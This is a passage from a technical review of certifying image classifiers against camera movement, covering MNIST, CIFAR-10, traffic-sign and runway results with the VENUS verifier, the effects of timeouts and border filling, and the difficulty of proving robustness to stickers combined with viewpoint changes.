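| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are best for roll and sideways movement, probably because roll only rotates the image and sideways movement only shears it, and both effects are common in training data. The rows for movement need careful interpretation because the formulas treat the digit or sign as if it were painted on the ground, which is not how a roadside sign looks from a passing car.

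The certified share on MNIST falls quickly as the yaw range grows, from 76% for 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. How much a given yaw changes the image depends on the focal length, which Durand and colleagues had to choose because the datasets don't include camera data. They don't publish the values, but the smallest critical angle of 72° implies a focal length of at least 3.1 times half the image's width. For a 28-pixel MNIST image, that minimum is about 43 pixels, at which a yaw of 5° shifts the digit by about 4 pixels and a yaw of 10° by nearly 8. MNIST digits have a margin of about 4 pixels, so at 10° many are partly outside the frame, and failure to certify an image in that range is little evidence that the network is at fault.

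The geometry for traffic signs also differs from a real system's. At the implied focal length, a 0.75 m sign fills the picture when the camera is only about 1.2 m away. In a system that detects and crops signs, cropping would also remove most of the shift. The yaw test is closer to the use of a classifier on the whole frame of a fixed camera.

### Uncertified images

The 0% share on traffic signs is partly due to timeouts. VENUS ran out of time in 178 (30%) of the 600 checks, which covered 100 signs and six kinds of movement. In the other 422, either the network mislabelled the original image or VENUS found an image within the bounds that the network mislabels. As in the shear test by Batten and colleagues, such an image need not correspond to any camera pose.

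The zero result reflects this particular traffic-sign network more than sign recognition in general. The network has two convolutional layers and takes 30×30-pixel images, and Durand and colleagues note that earlier work had already found the competition's traffic-sign networks fragile under small pixel perturbations.

Timeouts distort other comparisons. A wider CIFAR-10 network was certified for yaw on 6% of images, about the same as the 7% in the table. However, 50 of its 100 checks timed out, compared with one for the standard network, so with unlimited time its share could be anywhere from 6% to 56%. On MNIST, the share for yaw fell from 25% to 15% and 7% as the networks grew from two to four and six layers, with only three timeouts. Deeper networks may be less stable, but loose bounds also have more effect in them.

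Splitting the range of angles into smaller intervals would settle part of this question. Cohen and colleagues gained 12 points on MNIST by using 1° intervals instead of 6° ones, whereas Durand and colleagues certified each range without splitting it. Testing each image at many angles would also help, because no method could certify an image on which the test found a real error. Durand and colleagues don't report such a test, so the gap between the share of images they certified and the share that is actually stable remains unknown.

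In their last experiment, they trained a small network to tell whether a runway is visible in a 32×32-pixel image. It labelled about 91% of the test images correctly. The training included random rotations, shifts and perspective changes but no method aimed at robustness. VENUS certified 16% of the images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

The first figure is surprising because, for a level camera 100 m above the runway, a 10 cm shift in any direction moves the image by less than 0.02 pixels at this resolution, which should hardly ever change a label. Durand and colleagues don't state the simulated camera's height. Either it was much closer to the ground, or the verification failed for reasons that have little to do with the motion. The result shows how far the method is from certifying an aircraft system, but it is poor evidence that 10 cm of movement would make such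 a system misclassify an image.

### How the filling of the border affects the proof

Durand and colleagues compared five ways of filling the strip left empty when the camera turns, testing yaw on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages of images certified.

| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Repeated edge | Reflection | Wrapped from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
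| 0–5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Fillings that continue the picture smoothly do about eight points better in the smaller range. In the larger range, the choice of filling hardly matters because so few images are certified. For traffic signs, filling with a reflection instead of black didn't change the results, so the black strip doesn't explain the zeros.

This agrees with the earlier finding by Engstrom and colleagues that networks react partly to the border. It also means that a certificate holds only for images whose border strip is filled as in the proof, either with black or by reflection. A real camera would record the next piece of road or a neighbouring sign there, so neither certificate applies to its image. The cropping that *Alias-Free ViT* uses for shifts would avoid the problem.

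### A perturbation and a change of view together

All these certificates prove that F(t(x)) is correct for a clean image x and every warp t in the range. A sticker changes x to x + δ, so the proof no longer applies. If the sticker is known, one can photograph the altered sign and run the verification again on that picture. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that its adversarial examples keep fooling the network throughout a range of geometric transformations. An attacker could thus guarantee that an example works across the whole range, whereas EOT only optimizes its average success.

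A defender needs a proof that covers every δ an attacker might choose. For faint perturbations, a small change to the existing bounds could provide one. Bilinear interpolation averages pixels with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so if every pixel of δ lies between -ε and ε, every pixel of the warped δ does too. Lowering every lower bound by ε and raising every upper bound by ε would therefore cover all such perturbations under all poses in the range. The formulas of Batten and colleagues already allow for a change of brightness and contrast on top of the warp, but that change affects all pixels alike.

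None of the studies in this section reports a certificate for unknown perturbations combined with a change of viewpoint. Adding the perturbations would widen the bounds on pixel values and make proofs harder for networks that already have few certified images. Stickers are harder still, because an attacker can choose any colour for them, so the bounds would have to run from black to white for every pixel a sticker might cover. The stop-sign experiments show that ordinary networks fail under such attacks, so no method could prove those networks stable against them. A proof would require a network trained to recognise a sign from its uncovered parts.
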